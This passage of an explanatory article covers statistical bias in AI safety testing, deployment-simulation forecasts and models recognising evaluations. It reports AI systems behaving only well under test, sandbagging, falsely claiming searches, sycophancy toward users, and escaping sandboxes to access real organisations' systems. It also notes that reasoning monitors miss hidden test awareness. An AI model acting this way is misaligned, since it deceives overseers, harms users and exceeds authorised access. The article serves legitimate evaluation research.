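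The experiments on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using two search methods and four budgets. Over the 176 combinations, the winner's score differed from the value of the soft rule by 1.85 points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24, but the winner's score was not meant to estimate that value. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. They valued the candidates on the same table of scores from which they drew the samples, so this comparison also does not show how far a winner's score would fall on new questions.

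One smaller experiment, on law questions with a single model, did hold out questions from the entire process. SIREN estimated an accuracy of 32.7%, and the same soft rule scored 32.0% on the held-out questions. This check required 20 complete reruns of the search.

To evaluate a rule that always takes the best checkpoint, a developer can use the winner of each split instead of the weights. The average estimates the rule's error when it chooses on half the prompts. In the earlier example this would be 1.43%, slightly above the 1.30% for choosing on all the prompts. Different splits may pick different checkpoints, so the figure describes the selection procedure more than the model that users receive.

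### Limiting what the developer learns

None of the bootstraps helps much if the developer keeps running the same test during training. An alternative is to limit how much the developer learns from each test result.

*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that changes only if a new entry beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the competitor learns only that the entry did not do so. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposes a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst receives the training result and learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If not, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added, which limits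 how much any single held-out example can influence later decisions.

We can see why restricted feedback helps by counting the models that a search could produce. Suppose a developer trains 50 checkpoints in turn, and each may depend on the feedback so far. The test shows only the best failure rate to date, which starts at 3% and falls in steps of half a point. If everything else about the developer's decisions is fixed, there are about 232 million checkpoints that this process could ever produce. Applying the bound for many candidates to all of them gives these 95% upper limits for a checkpoint that passes all 1,000 prompts:

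| What the developer sees after each test | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 checkpoints are finished | 0.69% |
| The best rate so far, in steps of half a point | 2.2% |
| The exact number of failures | 29% |
| Which prompts failed | almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real search would usually cause far less bias. But the last row describes normal safety work. Developers read the failed responses to fix the faults, so hiding those responses would make the model less safe. Developers can practically keep two test sets, one that they study freely and another from which they see only a coarse result.

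Adding noise also works less well when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, noise of even half a percentage point would obscure it. A scheme that works well for accuracies around 75% may therefore need a much larger test set to measure safety failures.

### The coupled bootstrap: refitting with added noise

The methods described so far score finished checkpoints. *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques* (Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani, 2021) presents a method that instead estimates a fit's error from its training data, as Cp does. The method works for any fitting rule, including one that searches over many models and keeps the one with the smallest Cp.

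The idea is to turn one set of responses into two. For each response yᵢ the statistician draws noise ωᵢ with the same variance σ² as the noise in the data, and forms

yᵢ* = yᵢ + √α × ωᵢ

yᵢ† = yᵢ − ωᵢ / √α

where α is a small positive number. Both versions have the same mean as yᵢ. Their covariance is σ² − σ² = 0, so if the noise is Gaussian they are independent. The statistician fits the model to the first version, including any search, and measures its squared error on the second. Subtracting the average of ωᵢ²/α removes the extra noise in the second version, and averaging over many draws steadies the result.

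For any fitting rule, Oliveira and colleagues' estimate is exactly unbiased for the fixed-input error the rule would have if it were fitted to slightly noisier responses, with variance (1 + α)σ². They contrast this with the bootstraps of Efron, Breiman and Ye, which estimate covariances and have no clear exact target for a general fitting rule.

In the example with 50 useless predictors, the model with the smallest Cp has a reported error of 0.87 and a true error of 1.29 per observation. With α = 0.1, the coupled bootstrap's target is 1.34, because the selection rule fits more noise when the responses are noisier. With 100 refits, the random draws add variation to the estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A smaller α brings the target closer to 1.29, but the number of refits has to grow in proportion to 1/α to keep that variation the same.

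For rules with jumps, α should also not be too small. As α approaches zero, the average over infinitely many draws becomes Stein's estimate, which leaves out the jumps.

For a language model, the refits are the main obstacle. Oliveira and colleagues derive a rough, often pessimistic bound on the bias caused by the added noise. Keeping this bound below 10% with 10,000 responses would require an α of about 0.0014. Reducing the random error to 0.05σ² would then take roughly 100 fine-tuning runs. If the developer chose among checkpoints from several runs, each refit would have to repeat all of those runs.

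The result would still not be a failure rate. The method requires Gaussian responses with a known variance, which safety tuning does not produce, and like Cp it estimates error at the training inputs. Oliveira and colleagues outline extensions to other losses and distributions, but these would still estimate error on the training prompts rather than on new ones.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what they need and in what they estimate:

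| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test | New prompts, opened once | Failure rate of the released checkpoint | Uses up prompts |
| Bound for all candidates | A full count of possible checkpoints | Upper limit for the released checkpoint | Too high when checkpoints share failures |
| Shrinkage | All scores and a model of how true rates vary | Average true rate of such winners | Depends on that model |
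| Conditioning on the win | The scores and an exact selection rule | Failure rate of the winner | Unstable in close races |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Every checkpoint's verdict on every prompt | Average bias of the winner | Can correct too little or too much |
| SIREN | A frozen shortlist and a separate pool of prompts | Performance of a soft selection rule | May be far from the winner's rate |
| Limited feedback | Control over access to the test | Worst-case error despite repeated use | Hides the failures that developers want to repair |
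| Coupled bootstrap | Gaussian responses and many refits | Fixed-input error with slightly more noise | Training cost, and the wrong target for safety |

For a safety-tuned model, the fresh test is the best default because it is valid after any search, including an unrecorded one. If fresh prompts are unavailable, the bound for all candidates is the next safest choice when failures are rare. The bootstrap and shrinkage are more useful when there are enough failures to estimate how the checkpoints differ.

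The developer can also calculate before testing how many more prompts reuse requires. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most 0.1% of the time, a fresh test needs 2,995 prompts with no observed failures. If the developer uses the same prompts to choose among 50 checkpoints, the test needs 6,905.

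## From the safety test to deployment

Passing all 2,995 fresh prompts limits the failure rate only for prompts from the same source, as judged by the same grader. Users' requests come from a different source, so even a developer who knew every checkpoint's test failure rate exactly could be wrong about how often the released model fails in use.

### An exact score on the wrong prompts

Suppose the checkpoints' failure rates average 2% both on the test and in use, vary equally in both settings, and have a correlation of 0.3. If the relationship is linear, then

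expected deployment error = 2% + 0.3 × (true test failure rate − 2%)

A checkpoint that truly fails on 1% of test prompts is one percentage point better than average on the test. In use, we should expect it to be only 0.3 points better, with a failure rate of 1.7%. The published 1% is therefore 0.7 points too low, and adding prompts can't fix this because the 1% is already exact. A degrees-of-freedom penalty doesn't correct the error either, because it adjusts only for fitted noise, and the error would remain without any noise.

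A larger test can even increase this part of the gap. In the earlier example with 50 checkpoints, the true test failure rates had a standard deviation of 0.44 points and the checkpoints made independent errors. Adding the correlation of 0.3 gives these expected values for the winner:

| Test prompts | Reported rate | True test rate | Deployment error | Selection optimism | Shortfall from different requests |
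|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59% | 1.30% | 1.79% | 0.70 points | 0.49 points |
| Unlimited | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.70% | 0 | 0.70 points |

Unlimited prompts would eliminate the selection optimism, but the developer would also select more effectively for whatever is peculiar to the test. The larger test still helps because the released checkpoint is slightly safer in use. Choosing by test score would do nothing for users if the correlation between test and deployment error were zero, and would harm them if it were negative.

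The test scores alone can't reveal the correlation. To estimate it, a developer needs failure rates from real use for several models.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has such data, and in a study published in June 2026 Williams and colleagues used them to test a method called deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Sample real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
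2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the failures in each category with a fixed grader, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of failure, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from about 2 to 320 failures per 100,000 replies. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files.

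Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set before the release, then improved the method and registered a second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team applied the method to the earlier models retrospectively.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release, drawn from three of the four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

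The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way. The forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates for GPT-5.4, but assuming no change from GPT-5.2 gives 0.87. The registered test led to the same conclusion. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66).

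The simulation was more useful for predicting change. When a category's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast beat the previous release's rate in 8 of 11 cases. When the rate changed less, it did so in only 3 of 9. Some examples, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
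| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This was 21 times more common than forecast, and the previous release's rate would have been a more accurate prediction. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

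OpenAI's adversarial test, which consists of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave, covers nine of the categories. Between successive releases, the real rates in these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the adversarial test in 7 (54%). Three of the adversarial test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial test in 16.

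For GPT-5.4, the simulation also forecast the rates themselves better than estimates from the adversarial prompts did in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory because it corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much of a test improvement carries over to real use. In the 23 cases where both test rates are above zero, halving the failure rate on the adversarial prompts went with a fall of about a fifth in the real rate, a slope of 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was higher, at about 0.6, because the test rates varied more than the real ones. The 0.3 in the opening example is therefore plausible. However, these are differences between releases, not checkpoints, and sampling noise in the test scores lowers the slope.

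### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

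Both replayed rates come from GPT-5.4 in the same test environment, so the ratio between them reflects only the change in conversations. The remaining ratio reflects the replay environment. If one ratio is 0.5 and the other is 2, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

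Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a coding agent's next step depends on files, programs and network services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a third model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

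Deployment error also changes over time. The typical category's failure rate varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt. A forecast therefore needs to specify a date as well as a product, and recent conversations may be a better basis for it than a long history.

### Public conversations

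Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly ranked two models by failure rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

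In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models. Across all categories and models, the WildChat and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. They also ranked the models within each category, which removes the differences between common and rare failures, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57. The rank correlation is closer to what someone choosing between checkpoints needs to know, though five separately released models probably differ more than checkpoints from one training run.

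With the public data, the errors were about 37 times larger for failures related to tools and long tasks than for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where such failures could occur.

Tests with very different prompts can rank models in nearly the same order. When Sheahan and Carroll asked a grader to flag any misaligned behaviour in WildChat replies, the resulting ranking of 11 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios. This is evidence against a low correlation between tests and real use, at least for models from different companies and generations. However, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty, more than rare and serious failures.

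### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. That would help with rare failures on familiar kinds of request, but not with failures that depend on a new ability the model has no reason to use in the old conversations.

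A model could also deliberately misbehave so rarely that a test of limited size would probably miss it. Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do this by asking it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without a source of randomness or a procedure for generating it, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts, and neither did any other model tested. Current models therefore seem to be bad at this strategy.

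Replayed conversations are also subject to selection optimism if the developer uses them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 50 equally good checkpoints with independent errors each fail on average 20 times per 100,000 replies. If the developer replays 100,000 conversations with every checkpoint, the lowest count will average about 11, as it did with 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 2%. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one sample of conversations and forecasting from another.

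### Tests that models recognise

One reason to replay real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave finished GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copies labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests. The cues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on three measures of test awareness.

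These figures show what the model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it notices while working. The tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and scheming, and did not include a standard set of harmful requests, which may be harder to tell from real use. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that the open model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that someone might be testing it in 7.5% and 14% of responses to two common sets of harmful requests, and in 9.5% of responses to WildChat conversations.

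Replaying a conversation may not remove every clue that it is a test, because the earlier replies come from another model. Li and colleagues had models regenerate up to the last nine messages of real conversations and then judge whether the conversations were tests. Which model wrote the original replies still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the judgements. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested, as OpenAI did.

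### How choosing a checkpoint could select for test-only behaviour

Recognition matters for the choice of checkpoint if it changes some checkpoints' behaviour more than others'. Suppose two checkpoints both recognise 99% of test prompts as tests and mistake 5% of real requests for tests:

| Checkpoint | Failure rate when it thinks it is in a test | Failure rate otherwise | Test result | Deployment error |
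|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

A developer who relies on the test will release B, and adding test prompts would only make that mistake more certain. If recognition lowered both checkpoints' failure rates equally, the developer would still choose correctly between them, but the published failure rate would be too low.

There is evidence that such awareness changes during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The paper also tracks "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario.

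Later training, which included safety training, had different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

A developer choosing by the log test would prefer the later checkpoint, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether training taught that checkpoint to behave well for good reasons or just to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Selection doesn't always push towards awareness, though. On the other test, metagaming and misaligned actions rose together, so choosing the checkpoint with the better score would have favoured the one that metagamed less.

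### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give mixed results. According to the review by Donnelly and colleagues, in one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, altering the models' internal signals for this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. In a third, editing the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers.

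*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared 37 open models and found that different measures of awareness hardly agreed, with only 1 of 15 correlations between them statistically significant. However, models whose behaviour showed better test detection were also less resistant to safety framing (correlation −0.79). One would expect this pattern if recognising tests went together with behaviour that appears only in tests, but the study compares finished models, so it can't show that one causes the other.

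In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had "shown only modest behavioral effects". For Mythos 5.1, the company used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some transcripts, an early snapshot apparently recognised a test without mentioning it and behaved well. In others, it apparently recognised that the test was about refusing but complied with the harmful request anyway. Most of these transcripts came from a set that monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

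A developer can't reliably screen out test-aware checkpoints by reading their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute asked models after a task whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But the share of responses that mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

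Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable substitute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six open models could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Donnelly and colleagues set a harder task. They trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity. None did so reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

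Choosing among many checkpoints on tests that the models can recognise could plausibly select for behaviour that appears only in tests. Nobody seems to have published a direct experiment comparing the chosen checkpoint with the others on real or replayed traffic, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Correcting for the grader

Grader error also remains when sampling error has gone, but here a correction exists. If a developer knows how often the grader catches failures and how often it wrongly flags acceptable responses, the earlier formula for the graded rate can be solved for the true one:

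true failure rate = (graded rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

If the grader catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the correction turns a graded rate of 2.78% back into the true 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the grader's two error rates from a calibration set that both people and the grader have labeled. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

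That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If people check 200 acceptable responses to estimate a false-flag rate of 1%, the standard error of that estimate alone adds about 0.8 percentage points of uncertainty to the corrected failure rate, almost twice the sampling error from 1,000 test prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can make corrected estimates unstable, and that checking a poor grader can reveal that a comparison is unreliable without making it reliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reduces the problem by combining the human labels with a larger set marked only by the grader, and by limiting the grader's error rates to a plausible range.

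The grader's error rates may also differ between checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints both fail 2% of the time and the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses from each. If it catches 90% of one checkpoint's blunt failures but only 50% of the other's subtle ones, the graded failure rates are 2.78% and 1.98%. The checkpoint with the subtle failures looks 0.8 percentage points safer, and a correction based on the blunt failures would leave most of that error in place. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a grader's error rates for one agent can't in general be applied to another. It recommends auditing a random sample of each agent's work and reporting a range of possible values where the calibration data don't cover the agent.

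Deployment simulation doesn't solve this problem, because the same grader marks the forecasts and the real conversations. If a category has 20 real failures per 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a thousand, it will report about 120 failures both before and after release. The forecast will look perfect even though both numbers are about six times too high. The reported correlation of 0.91 is therefore evidence about graded rates.

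Detecting some failures also depends on what information the grader has. For example, it may need the model's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The grader may also be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The company used a different model, Mythos 5, as the judge in its main behavioural audit.

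### The GPT-4o update

A test can also omit a failure that matters in deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

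OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of real users making real requests. The participants seemed to like it and didn't know of any reason to object to a more agreeable model. But the company measured approval, which sycophancy can increase, so the result would have been misleading even with a perfect sample of requests.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The measurements missed an interaction between changes, and no correction for the number of changes tried would have revealed it.

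After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. The 20 categories in its later deployment simulation include encouraging unhealthy dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs.

### Incidents that internal evaluations missed

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal alignment evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox meant to keep the model away from other files. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity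 because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

The card also credits outsiders with discovering more serious incidents, but Anthropic's earlier *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found three cases in its own review of test transcripts. Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate report from the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

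Anthropic's review of about 141,000 transcripts also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because the search had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. The company found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By then the incident had been on record for months, in a test meant to measure hacking skill rather than respect for boundaries.

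Anthropic has since added measures of sandbox escape to its automated audit. The card lists other areas where the audit is weak, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, and languages other than English. New tests for known failures are useful, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that when developers turn failures caught in use into tests and then train models to do well on them, they could keep favouring models that misbehave only when they correctly believe nobody is monitoring them.
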